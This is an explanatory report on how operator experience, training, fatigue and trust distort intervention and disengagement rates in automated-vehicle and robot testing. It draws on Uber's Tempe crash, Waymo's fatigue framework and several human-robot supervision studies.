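When a robot learns from corrections, the supervisor's timing can also change which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared six methods under simulated supervisors that intervened at random, after a single poor action, or after stalled progress. The ranking of the methods depended on the supervisor, and only the simulated supervisor that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking as four real people.

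### When the supervised driver is also learning

Vay, a Berlin company, has people drive cars remotely from a desk with screens, pedals and a steering wheel. During training, a safety driver sits in the car and can override the remote driver. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) used this arrangement to study how the override rate changes as the remote driver gains experience. The remote driver takes the place of the automated system, so their learning is a useful parallel to software that improves between versions.

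The data cover 25 remote drivers and 14,292 km in Las Vegas, with 183 overrides, or about 20.6 per 1,000 miles. The rate fell steeply over each remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. The three best-documented kinds of error account for 145 of the overrides:

| Reason for the override | First 200 km, per 100 km | 200 to 800 km, per 100 km | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the lane | 0.82 | 0.07 | 12 |
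| Braking too late for a sign or signal | 0.65 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Reacting too late to other road users or obstacles | 1.19 | 0.20 | 6 |

The remote drivers seem to have improved, but the safety drivers may also have become more tolerant, particularly if they knew how much practice the remote driver had. Hans and Adamy can't measure that effect directly because they recorded the remote drivers' experience but not the safety drivers'. Their table allows a partial check. If the safety drivers' tolerance were the main cause, the steepest fall should be in the cases that depend most on their judgment, such as whether a remote driver is reacting too slowly to a pedestrian. The steepest fall is in lane departures, which are easier to see. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, although the later counts are small (only seven lane departures after the first 200 km).

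The group also shrank, from 25 remote drivers in the first 200 km to 18 in the next stage and 16 in the last. If the weaker drivers left early, the average would have improved even if no one got better. The same can happen among safety operators when nervous or inattentive people leave.

The researchers had removed overrides that they blamed on other road users or technical faults, and kept those where they thought the safety driver had stepped in appropriately. They say they still can't tell whether the remaining errors would have led to danger. Some depended heavily on the safety driver's opinion. In 10 of the 14 overrides at changing traffic lights, the researchers classed the remote driver's decision to keep going or brake too hard as wrong.

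### What the industry's guidance requires

The main American guidance is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight*, published in November 2019, at about the time of the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash. It recommends selecting drivers with at least three years' driving experience, a clean recent record and a suitable attitude. Candidates should like new technology but expect it to fail.

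Training starts with manual driving on a closed course, including evasive manoeuvres. Operators then learn how the sensors work and where they are weak, so they know how far to trust the system. They watch the car handle staged scenes with a known outcome, then practise taking over when it has a fault or meets a situation beyond its abilities. They must pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before supervising on public roads, at first alongside experienced staff. Refresher courses let them practise skills they rarely need on the road.

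These exercises could shift the threshold in different directions. Someone who has seen the car handle a staged scene well will probably tolerate a similar scene on the road. Training with deliberate faults makes failure seem common, and under the earlier formula, an operator should intervene more readily when danger is more common. Suppose that half of the doubtful situations on the training course are dangerous, compared with 5% on the road, and that a missed collision is as bad as 19 needless takeovers. The best threshold is then about −0.5 on the course and 1.0 on the road. An operator who kept using the course's threshold on the road would intervene about 70 times per 1,000 miles instead of 19. Real operators would presumably adjust after some uneventful weeks. The rate would then fall for reasons unrelated to the software, and it might jump again after a refresher course.

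The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium doesn't set a numerical threshold for takeovers or describe a test of whether different operators would take over at the same moment. So two companies could follow its advice closely and still produce very different intervention rates.

*Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018, 2020) incorporated the consortium's advice into a recommended practice from SAE, the engineering body that also defines the levels of driving automation. It recommends that companies pair novices with experienced testers so that they learn "the appropriate reactions in various situations". SAE's public summary doesn't give a number for when those reactions should begin. Pairing probably makes a crew more consistent, since new operators pick up their mentor's threshold for taking over. It could also make the thresholds at two sites diverge if their senior operators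 have different habits. The guidance doesn't cover collecting data on the operators' own performance, which an outsider would need to detect that divergence.

BSI, the British national standards body, recommends skills tests and refresher training "for consistency in operator competence" in its guide *PAS 1884* (2021). According to the scope statement in BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, the guide also covers training on how the vehicle should and shouldn't behave, "abort criteria", and keeping records of training and performance. Abort criteria could work as a shared threshold for taking over if a company wrote them as observable limits. The scope statement doesn't set any such limits or mention a test of agreement between operators, and BSI doesn't offer the guide as a certification scheme. A claim to follow PAS 1884 therefore doesn't show that two crews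 have the same threshold.

The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) leaves training to the organisation that runs the trial. It says operators should know the situations in which they may need to intervene, and it recommends that the vehicle record every intervention and its time. An analyst could use those records to compare the operators in one crew if the organisation also records who was supervising.

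### Uber's course before and after 2018

Uber's self-driving unit changed its training so much after the Tempe crash that its operators before and after the crash were, in effect, different groups. According to the NTSB, the earlier course lasted three weeks. In the first week, usually in Pittsburgh, trainees learned company policy and practised operating a test car under an instructor. For the other two weeks, an experienced operator coached them in their home city, on real roads and with paying passengers. Trainees took a test after each of these two parts and a final exam.

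The course covered cyclists, jaywalkers, animals and aggressive drivers. Trainees also learned to "hover", keeping their hands near the steering wheel and a foot near the brake while the car drove itself. Hovering lets operators take over sooner after deciding to, which affects the intervention count. If 30% of the remaining harmless situations resolve on their own each second, as in the earlier example, an operator who needs an extra half-second to reach the controls will make 16% fewer harmless interventions.

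The operator in the Tempe crash finished this course in July 2017. She then worked 40 hours a week, which would come to over 1,200 hours by March 2018, but she had driven for only 234 hours, 152 of them in automated mode. Length of employment is therefore a poor measure of supervising experience. She had driven the crash route 73 times.

She had trained to work in a crew of two, in which a second operator called out road signs and watched for odd behaviour by the car. Uber began to phase out the second operator in autumn 2017, and she started working alone that October. A crew's certificates may not reflect such a change in the job.

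After the crash, Uber replaced the operator role with "mission specialist". New recruits needed 30 hours of training and assessment before they could drive a test car manually on the road, and further training before they could supervise it in self-driving mode. Uber added material on emergency manoeuvres, fatigue and distraction to the basic course, along with drills to break poor driving habits. It also told recruits what counted as an infraction, whereas the Tempe operator's file contained no signed acknowledgement that she had been trained on the infraction policy.

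These changes should have made operators quicker and better at spotting danger, but Uber's intervention rate can't be used to measure their effect. When testing resumed in December 2018, the company had also put two people back in every car, switched on Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, cut the top speed to 25 mph and confined the cars to a one-mile loop. Any of these could change the number of takeovers. To measure the effect of training alone, Uber would have had to compare operators from both courses in the same cars on the same loop.

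### What to record about a crew

Crew experience can change the average rate even if no individual operator changes. Suppose that a company runs the same software on the same roads in spring and autumn, and that each experience group keeps its own intervention rate:

| Operator's hours supervising this system | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Share of miles in spring | Share of miles in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
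| Under 100 | 24 | 50% | 10% |
| 100 to 500 | 15 | 30% | 30% |
| Over 500 | 10 | 20% | 60% |
| **Whole crew** | | **18.5** | **12.9** |

The crew's overall rate, in the last row, falls by 30% from spring to autumn because novices drove half the miles in spring and only a tenth in autumn. If the company then hired a new class of operators, the rate would rise again and the software would seem to have got worse. A company can avoid misreading these changes by publishing the rate for each experience group, or by recalculating the autumn rate using each group's share of the spring miles.

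The log has to identify the operator on every trip, by a code if privacy requires it, so that analysts can compare operators' training and experience. The company should record each operator's hours in automated mode separately from hours of manual driving and time in the job, and note how many of the automated hours were with the current software and on the current route. Experience from before a major update may be partly out of date, because the operator has learned to expect faults that no longer exist.

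The training record should list the date and content of each course, including refreshers, because "fully trained" could mean either of Uber's courses. It should also include how many staged failures the operator faced, whether they passed on the first attempt and which mentor coached them on the road. If one mentor's trainees all take over unusually late, the mentor is a likely cause.

To account for turnover, an analyst needs the dates on which operators joined, left or changed role, and the reasons if possible. The analyst can then check whether the intervention rate fell among the operators who stayed or only because others left. If the company dismissed several operators for missing hazards, the remaining crew may intervene more often and still be safer.

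Finally, the record should include a test of whether operators agree on when to take over. For instance, they could all watch the same recordings and mark the moment they would do so. A driving test can't replace this, because two operators can both pass it even if one would take over two seconds before the other.

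## Check hours on shift, fatigue and attention

Even a well-trained operator with clear instructions doesn't supervise equally well for a whole shift. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026) defines vigilance as the ability to remain attentive and alert over a sustained period, particularly towards a specific task. The vigilance decrement is the decline of that ability as the task goes on. Supervising a test vehicle encourages this decline because so little happens. In the earlier example, an operator with a takeover threshold of 1.5 intervened once every 102 miles, or about once every four hours at an average of 25 mph.

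Lack of sleep is only one source of fatigue. Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, in *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, use a model that also includes fatigue from a task that demands too much, such as driving in heavy traffic, or too little. The second kind, called passive fatigue, is the more likely problem in a car that drives itself. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier research suggesting that its first signs can appear after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving with no other task. An operator who slept well can therefore become less alert within the first hour, and one on a night shift may also be short of sleep.

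### Missing a hazard, noticing it late and hesitating to act

A less attentive operator may miss a hazard, notice it late, or notice it in time but be less willing to act. Each of these can lower the intervention rate, but some add more danger than others.

A tired operator may miss hazards by looking at a dangerous scene without taking much of it in. They may see a pedestrian, for example, without noticing that the pedestrian is about to cross. In the signal-detection example, true hazards would then produce less perceived danger. If their mean falls from 2 to 1, while the harmless situations and the threshold of 1.5 stay the same, only 31% of dangerous situations exceed the threshold. The operator then acts on 1.5 of the 5 dangerous situations instead of 3.5, while the number of precautionary interventions stays at 6.3.

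The total falls from 9.8 to 7.9 interventions per 1,000 miles, so miles per intervention rise from 102 to 127. The vehicle seems to have improved by 24%, but the collisions the operator misses have risen from 1.5 to 3.5 per 1,000 miles.

An operator who sees everything one second late can produce the same total. If 30% of the unresolved harmless situations resolve each second, as assumed earlier, precautionary interventions fall from 6.3 to 4.4, and the total is again 7.9. An operator who is slightly more reluctant to act, with a threshold of 1.65 instead of 1.5, also intervenes 7.9 times.

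| Operator | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Precautionary | Needed | Missed collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 9.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Sees less danger in true hazards | 7.9 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Notices everything one second late | 7.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 or more |
| Less willing to act (threshold 1.65) | 7.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The late operator's missed collisions stay at 1.5 only if the operator can still prevent the other collisions after a one-second delay.

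Tiredness could raise the intervention rate rather than lower it. In the earlier example of blurred perception, harmless situations also looked more alarming, and interventions rose to 24.5 per 1,000 miles. Whether the rate rises or falls depends on how harmless scenes look to a tired operator, which an experiment can't show if it measures only responses to real hazards.

### Experiments on long supervision

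In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards that the automation might not detect. As the drive went on, they detected a much smaller share of the hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. These results are consistent with an operator missing some hazards and noticing others late, but part of the fall in detections could come from a rising threshold, as Skinner and Giesbrecht warned about such experiments in general.

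In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had participants drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads, both manually and with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The researchers timed responses to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance worsened more over time with the automation on than in manual driving, so the automation seems to have added to the ordinary effect of a long drive.

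Response times also differed between the cars and were longest in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute these differences to the design of the in-vehicle interfaces. If they are right, the same operator may react more slowly in one car than in another, so a company can't assess its operators' alertness without considering the vehicle. But a detection task measures readiness to respond rather than judgment of traffic, and slower responses to it don't necessarily mean missed takeovers.

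The best evidence from working operators comes from *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025), a study of all eight operators of a small shuttle service in Linköping, Sweden. The shuttles travel at about 13 km/h on a 3.7 km route through a university campus and a suburb. In one part of the study, operators wore electrodes and eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. Every five minutes they rated their sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

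The participants' sleepiness ratings rose by about one point over 50 minutes, their blinks grew longer and their heart rates fell. They took a break between the first and last hours, and didn't rate themselves as significantly sleepier in the last hour than in the first, although their blinks were slightly longer. This suggests that time since the last break may matter more than time since the start of the shift, at least over an afternoon. The two sessions were only about three hours apart, so they show little about the end of a ten-hour night shift.

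The eye-tracking results are more worrying. The researchers had defined in advance where operators needed to look at six places on the route. Operators failed to look left in 21% of the times they should have, right in 38% and behind the shuttle in 58%. They divided their glances in much the same way in both hours, so time on shift is unlikely to explain the missed glances. The operators may have relied on peripheral vision or trusted the shuttle to watch the sides, and most had done the job for over a year. Ahlström and colleagues also cite reports from outside the recorded sessions of shuttles running red lights and hitting obstacles, which they take as signs that operators sometimes fail to step in.

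The other part of the study followed the operators for 62 days. They had slept for less than six hours before 27% of their shifts, but only about 1% of their sleepiness ratings before or after a shift reached 7, the level the researchers counted as sleepy. A mathematical model that used sleep, time of day and hours on task predicted sleepiness in about 4% of shifts. Ahlström and colleagues call this a best case because the employer had picked healthy, committed bus drivers, who spent only 60% of their working days on the shuttles and could take short breaks when needed. Results would probably be worse at a company with longer shifts and fewer breaks.

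Jarosch and colleagues found that fatigue did not measurably worsen takeovers. Fifty-six BMW employees each took two rides of about 30 minutes in a driving simulator. On one ride they did a task meant to be monotonous, touching a tablet screen whenever the letter "p" appeared among other letters. On the other they answered quiz questions. After 25 minutes the car prompted them to take over because of either an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

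The letter task made people sleepier, by their own ratings and by how long their eyes were closed, but they took over about as fast after it as after the quiz. When there was an accident ahead, they took an average of 2.65 seconds after the letter task and 3.14 after the quiz. When a sensor failed, they took 2.47 seconds after the letter task and 2.31 after the quiz. Neither difference in takeover time was statistically significant. There was one crash after each task.

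This is good evidence that mild passive fatigue doesn't necessarily impair a person's response to an alarm. The study doesn't test a safety operator's main job, because the participants were watching a tablet and the car alerted them when they had to act. Fatigue could therefore reduce the takeovers that depend on a person noticing something while barely affecting handovers the system initiates. Jarosch and colleagues also thought a longer ride might have revealed an effect.

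All of these tests are short compared with a working day. *Supporting Statement B* (2024) describes a proposed US simulator study of automated trucks that would observe fatigue and distraction over 14 hours of driving, which is much closer to the hours a test operator can work.

### The Tempe crash

In Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the operator intervened too late. She normally worked from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., Friday to Monday, with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks per shift, according to the NTSB. She had completed the same loop 73 times before and had worked alone since October 2017. Removing the second operator let Uber run more cars, and the company argued that a new tablet made it simple enough for one person to watch the road and record unusual events.

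Anyone's attention might fade on a long, repetitive shift. Three former Uber operators interviewed for an article archived by the AI Incident Database described exhaustion, boredom and a false sense of security. Operators in several cities had worked eight- to ten-hour shifts on repetitive loops, with few breaks.

But the NTSB ruled out operator fatigue as a factor in the crash. On 18 March 2018 the operator started at 7:30 p.m., later than usual, and had seven hours available for sleep the night before. She had been driving for about 45 minutes when the car hit the pedestrian at 9:58 p.m. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone.

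Records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on the operator's account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. She told investigators that she had been attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash, but its log contains no interaction at that time. The in-car video shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes (34%) that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap of the loop, on the same section of road as the later crash.

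The operator looked down again six seconds before the impact. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 0.4 seconds later, though the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was traveling at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

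Turning the wheel switched off the automated system, so a simple count would include this takeover as an intervention and give it the same weight as one made with five seconds to spare. Telling the two apart requires logging how much time was left before a collision.

On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Like the participants in Jarosch and colleagues' simulator, she responded to an alarm. A company that tested its operators only with alarms could have judged her fit to supervise.

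Phone use should not be treated as evidence of fatigue, because the two call for different checks. Fatigue from monotony should grow during a spell of supervision and ease after a break, while phone use can start in the first minute. In the Tempe case, the NTSB linked the operator's distraction to complacency about the automation, which is a matter of trust. Boredom may well make people reach for their phones, but the case doesn't prove that it did so here. Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely checked the videos.

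Distraction can also make a vehicle look better. If the rested operator in the example missed every doubtful situation in 34% of the miles, interventions would fall from 9.8 to 6.5 per 1,000 miles and missed collisions would rise from 1.5 to 2.7. The actual effect of looking down that often would probably be smaller, because many situations last longer than a glance. In the three minutes before the crash, 16 of the operator's 23 looks down lasted less than three seconds.

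### How Waymo and Uber manage fatigue

Waymo met the problem early. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that volunteer test drivers in Google's self-driving project, from which Waymo grew, often became distracted or showed signs of fatigue even though the company had told them to pay attention. In *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022), Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues propose a system for test operators that combines prevention, monitoring and mitigation. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes its five parts:

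- **Education.** Operators learn how to prevent fatigue, how to recognise it and what to do about it.
- **Self-reports.** They fill in regular surveys about how alert they feel. Supervisors can respond with a break or some physical activity, and the surveys don't count as a measure of performance.
- **Real-time monitoring.** If a monitoring system detects signs of fatigue, it can alert the operator with a sound, a flashing light or a vibrating seat, and send live video to a remote reviewer.
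- **Extra engagement.** During monotonous stretches, operators get small tasks, such as answering a question by pressing a button on the steering wheel.
- **Adaptive scheduling.** Waymo plans shifts and breaks to limit fatigue, and gives operators other work if they aren't fit to supervise that day.

The self-reports will work only if operators can admit to being tired without losing pay or standing. Answering the button tasks takes slightly more of an operator's attention away from the road. There is better evidence that these tasks keep people awake than that they help them notice hazards. In Jarosch and colleagues' experiment, the quiz prevented the rise in sleepiness but didn't make takeovers reliably faster.

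Before the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators' hours but had no fatigue policy. Operators could drive for up to ten hours after eight hours off duty. They had to take a break after 4.5 hours of sustained driving, and Uber recommended one every 2.5 hours. In February 2018, a month before the crash, an email reminded supervisors that a tired operator could go home without being disciplined.

When testing resumed that December, Uber adopted a fatigue policy and limited each operator to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator had looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The camera was probably the more relevant change for a case like Tempe, because a two-hour limit doesn't address phone use in the first hour. Two hours is also much longer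 than the 40 minutes in which participants in the 2018 simulator study became markedly worse at detecting hazards.

Breaks still have reasonable support. Prendez reviewed 52 studies of ways to maintain vigilance and found 18 strategies. Sleep, breaks and changes to the task were among the most sustainable in real workplaces. Changes to the task could include having the two people in a test car swap roles.

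### Why better supervision can raise the rate

An effective fatigue programme may make the vehicle look worse. If operators who underestimate real hazards become fully alert, miles per intervention in the example fall back from 127 to 102. An outsider might blame the latest software, even though operators now miss fewer than half as many collisions.

The monitoring may also add interventions. A chime can make an operator look up in time to act on a situation they would otherwise have missed. An operator who knows that a supervisor will review the video may lower their threshold and take over a little sooner to avoid seeming inattentive.

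Some of the changes could push the count down. Waymo's framework includes a second alert after a switch to manual control, to guard against operators turning off the automation by accident. Accidental switches look like interventions in a crude log, so preventing them lowers the rate. If tired operators had been reacting to harmless scenes, rest would also reduce those false alarms. A company should therefore publish the date of any change to shifts, breaks or monitoring, and avoid comparing rates from before and after that date as if only the software had changed.

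### How to check a data set for time-of-shift effects

The log needs to record when each operator's shift started, when they took breaks and when the automation was on. An analyst can then calculate the intervention rate for each hour since the start of the shift and, separately, for each half-hour since the last break. The Linköping results suggest that the second calculation may show a decline that the first one does not. In robot trials, the analyst can count attempts since the last break instead of half-hours.

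Time since the last takeover is also worth checking. In Jarosch and colleagues' simulator, people's blinks became shorter again after they took control, so an intervention may make an operator more alert for a while.

Time of day is the main obstacle. On a shift from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., the last hours fall after midnight, when the roads are emptier and there is less to intervene in. A falling rate over such a shift could come entirely from lighter traffic. Staggered shifts help to separate the two, and Uber's Tempe schedule was well suited to this. From Tuesday to Thursday, four teams were on duty at 8 p.m., each at a different point in its shift:

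| Team | Shift | Hours since start at 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 2 p.m. to 10:30 p.m. | 6 |
| Foxtrot | 3 p.m. to 11:30 p.m. | 5 |
| Delta | 6 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. | 2 |
| Hotel | 7 p.m. to 3:30 a.m. | 1 |

If Bravo and Foxtrot intervened less often than Delta and Hotel at that hour, on the same loop with the same software, traffic would probably not explain the difference. The teams could still differ in temperament, because operators may choose their shifts (the operator in the crash had requested hers). The analyst should check whether the pattern reverses at another time of day, or compare each operator's intervention rates early and late in a shift.

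System-initiated disengagements are a useful control because they don't depend on anyone noticing a hazard. Their rate should stay level if the driving is equally difficult throughout the shift. If it stays level while operators intervene less often, the operators' behavior has probably changed. If both rates fall by a similar amount, the driving may have been easier late in the shift.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9.8 and 7.9 interventions per 1,000 miles at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 38,000 miles each from rested and tired operators, or roughly 670 interventions in total, assuming each is independent of the others. Seegert and colleagues' trial had 30 interventions, far too few to detect such an effect. A flat rate over the day in a trial of that size would not be evidence that its operators stayed alert.

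With enough interventions, an analyst can also look for the cause of a decline. If simulation or expert review shows that needed interventions become less frequent late in the shift while precautionary ones hold steady, operators are probably missing hazards. If precautionary interventions decline instead, operators are either noticing hazards later or waiting for more danger before they act. In both cases, they take over with less time left before a potential collision. Video of the operator's eyes may help distinguish the two, because someone who looks at a hazard for two seconds before acting probably noticed it and waited.

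The analyst should also find out who was still working at the end of the shift. If tired operators go home early or move to other work, as Uber's email allowed and Waymo's framework recommends, only the more alert ones remain in the late hours. The intervention rate may then look steady even though many operators' attention declined.

When interventions are too rare for these checks, an analyst can use the method from Linköping. The analyst lists the places on a fixed test route where an operator must look in a particular direction, then uses video to count how often operators fail to look there in each hour of the shift. This produces data on every lap, even when nobody takes over.

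## Check how far operators trust the system

Trust is the operator's expectation that the machine will handle a situation without help. It can change even when the instructions, crew and shifts stay the same, because operators keep learning from what the machine does. Someone who has watched a car handle hundreds of left turns will probably wait a little longer before reaching for the wheel on the next one.

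### The feedback loop

After a period without trouble, operators trust the system more and wait for stronger signs of danger before taking over, so interventions become rarer. If operators and managers take the lower rate as proof that the software has improved, trust rises further and the rate falls again, even if the software hasn't changed. This can continue until an obvious failure, such as a near-collision. Operators then take over at the slightest doubt, and the rate jumps.

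More trust is appropriate if the machine has improved. In the earlier signal-detection example, the best threshold rose from 1.0 to about 1.8 when the share of doubtful situations that were dangerous fell from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. An operator who moves to 1.8 when the vehicle is as faulty as before trusts it too much. The table compares these cases, again with 100 doubtful situations per 1,000 miles, and adds an operator whose threshold has dropped to 0.5 after a fright.

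| Case | Dangerous situations | Threshold | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Miles per intervention | Missed collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 52 | 0.8 |
| Vehicle improves and trust follows | 1 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 254 | 0.4 |
| Only trust rises | 5 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 165 | 2.2 |
| Same vehicle after a fright | 5 | 0.5 | 34.0 | 29 | 0.3 |

The intervention rate falls by about 80% if the vehicle improves and by about 69% if only trust rises, so either change would look like progress on a chart. But missed collisions roughly halve with the improved vehicle and nearly triple with the unimproved one. After the fright, the intervention rate makes the unimproved vehicle look more than five times worse than before, although its operator now misses fewer collisions than at any earlier point. The complacency that the NTSB linked to the Tempe operator's distraction is an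 extreme case of trusting a vehicle more than its performance justifies.

### How much trust can change the rate

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) estimated the size of the effect for a robot. College students supervised a simulated mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a moving base, as it took objects off grocery shelves. The robot succeeded 97% of the time in easy trials, where the arm had a clear path to the object, and 75% of the time in difficult trials, where an obstacle stood in the way. The robot sometimes asked for help. When it didn't, the participant could let it try, or interrupt it beforehand and collect the object with a joystick.

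The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, and scored nothing if the participant interrupted. Interrupting therefore made sense only if the participant thought the robot's chance of success was below 4/7, or about 57%. The actual chance was well above that even in difficult trials, so participants who couldn't foresee particular failures would have scored best by never interrupting.

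The researchers inferred trust from behaviour. They assumed that each person was always in one of two hidden states, high or low trust, and that successes, failures and requests for help could move the person between them. An algorithm then searched for the probabilities that best explained the records of 33 people, who had completed 71 trials each. It produced these chances that a person would let the robot continue when it hadn't asked for help:

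| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trial | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Difficult trial | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Trust hardly matters in easy trials, but in difficult ones it changes the chance of an interruption from 6% to 57%. Suppose that 40% of trials are difficult and the robot never asks for help. The interruption rates are then

*high trust:* 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 0% = 2.4%

*low trust:* 0.4 × 57% + 0.6 × 3% = 24.6%

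The same robot therefore appears ten times worse under supervisors who distrust it. If all the trials were easy, the intervention rate would be 0% under supervisors who trust the robot and 3% under those who don't, so trust should distort the rate most on hard tasks.

These are model estimates, and the 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.15, which puts the low-trust rate between roughly 19% and 31%. The method is also partly circular, because the algorithm learns to identify low trust from the interruptions that low trust is supposed to explain. As a check, Mangalindan and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust each time the robot cleared a shelf. The model's estimates rose with the ratings, so the hidden state is probably related to trust.

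A tenfold difference is also an extreme case. Participants actually interrupted 18.5% of difficult trials and 0.6% of easy ones, which is consistent with a group that spent about a quarter of its time in the low-trust state. If 40% of trials were difficult, that group would interrupt about 7.8% of all trials.

### How trust falls and recovers

The same model estimates that a failure in an easy trial turned high trust into low trust with probability 0.71, compared with 0.33 in a difficult trial, presumably because people forgive a robot for failing at something hard. A success restored lost trust with probability 0.64 in a difficult trial but never in an easy one.

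Interrupting can prolong distrust, because a person who steps in doesn't find out whether the robot would have succeeded. In the fitted model, someone with low trust has about a 29% chance of regaining it in a difficult trial. If that person always let the robot try, the chance would be about 51%. These figures are rough because the model's probabilities for people with low trust are uncertain, but they suggest that a nervous crew could stay nervous long after the fault that alarmed it is gone.

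A robot can also reduce interruptions without getting better at its task. In a second experiment with 18 people, Mangalindan and colleagues had the robot ask for help in difficult trials whenever the model estimated that trust was low. Participants interrupted it less and trusted it more than when it never asked. Requests for help replaced some interruptions, so an evaluator should count both.

### When the supervisor has a second job

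Test operators often have a second task, such as tagging events on a tablet. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 people supervised the same kind of shelf robot while keeping a mouse cursor inside a moving ball. This time the participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every trial, and the researchers built the model from those ratings.

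For difficult trials, they estimated the chance that a person would let the robot continue as

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(0.20*T* + 0.40*G* − 2.7))

where *T* is trust and *G*, also from 0 to 10, is how well the person had been doing at the ball task, which stands for how absorbed they were in it. With *G* at 8.5, a typical value, a fall in trust from 9 to 3 raises the chance of an interruption from 8% to 21%. With trust at 7.4, a fall in *G* from 8.5 to 5 raises it from 10% to 31%. Attention to the second task therefore mattered at least as much as trust.

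People interrupted in 9.5% of cases when they also had to follow a ball, compared with 17.3% in the researchers' earlier study, which didn't include that task. The studies had different participants, and few of them, but a company that gives its operators an extra duty could see its intervention rate nearly halve for this reason alone, without better software or growing trust.

Mangalindan and Srivastava also modeled trust after each trial as 0.92 times its previous value plus an amount that depends on what happened in the trial. Starting from 7, a success in a difficult trial raises trust to 7.2 and a failure lowers it to 6.0. It then takes four successes in a row to get back to 7. An interruption lowers trust to 6.3, though people may interrupt because their trust is already slipping.

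The two studies found different effects of easy successes. In the experiment with the ball, easy successes raised trust almost as much as difficult ones (0.76 against 0.78 in the formula), but in the experiment without it, they did not restore any trust. Neither study is large enough to settle the question. If easy successes do build trust, operators who spend a month on quiet highways may start city tests with a higher threshold for taking over, and the city intervention rate will fall even if the system has not improved.

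### Learning to leave robots alone

Experienced operators describe the same change in themselves. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied two experts from CSIRO's team in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots search tunnels and caves. Each expert had completed about 100 runs. In each of six pairs of 30-minute missions, an operator first directed three or four robots as they searched a course for hidden objects, then watched them search the same course but was not allowed to steer them.

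The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator's help and 81 without it. Watching them do so well alone changed the operators' attitude. One said the lesson was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in. He also recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the software and took over to prevent damage, but their takeover caused the robots to roll over and be damaged.

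This trust was partly justified, since the same operator said the software had advanced significantly in the previous six to twelve months. A fall in interventions over that period would therefore reflect better robots as well as more relaxed operators. Operators also often stepped in to save time rather than to avert danger, and in those cases trust meant accepting that the robots would eventually succeed without help.

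The operators' conclusions depended on which run they watched. On one course, the robots found 14 of the 16 objects on their own, as many as they had found with an operator's help, and the operator who was watching advised leaving them alone. On the same course, the other operator watched the robots find only 7 on their own, after they had found 14 under his direction, and concluded that the narrow passages needed an operator. A single run could have left the two operators with quite different thresholds for taking over from the same software.

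Another operator said that after trouble with the robots he wanted to intervene more often than the day before, though he couldn't tell whether his mood or the harder course was to blame. Robinson and colleagues collected these accounts in interviews and didn't measure whether the operators later intervened less. The operator who had advised leaving the robots alone also recommended showing new recruits an autonomous run to build their trust. If a company did this, its recruits would probably intervene less from their first shift, which would lower its intervention rate.

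### What the early California reports show about trust

For cars, the evidence is more indirect. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, used California's disengagement reports for September 2014 to November 2015 to study drivers' trust. In months when cars disengaged automatically more often per mile, drivers also took over manually more often per mile. The correlation was 0.73, or 0.82 using running totals. The researchers suggested that drivers who experience more automatic disengagements trust the car less and so take over more.

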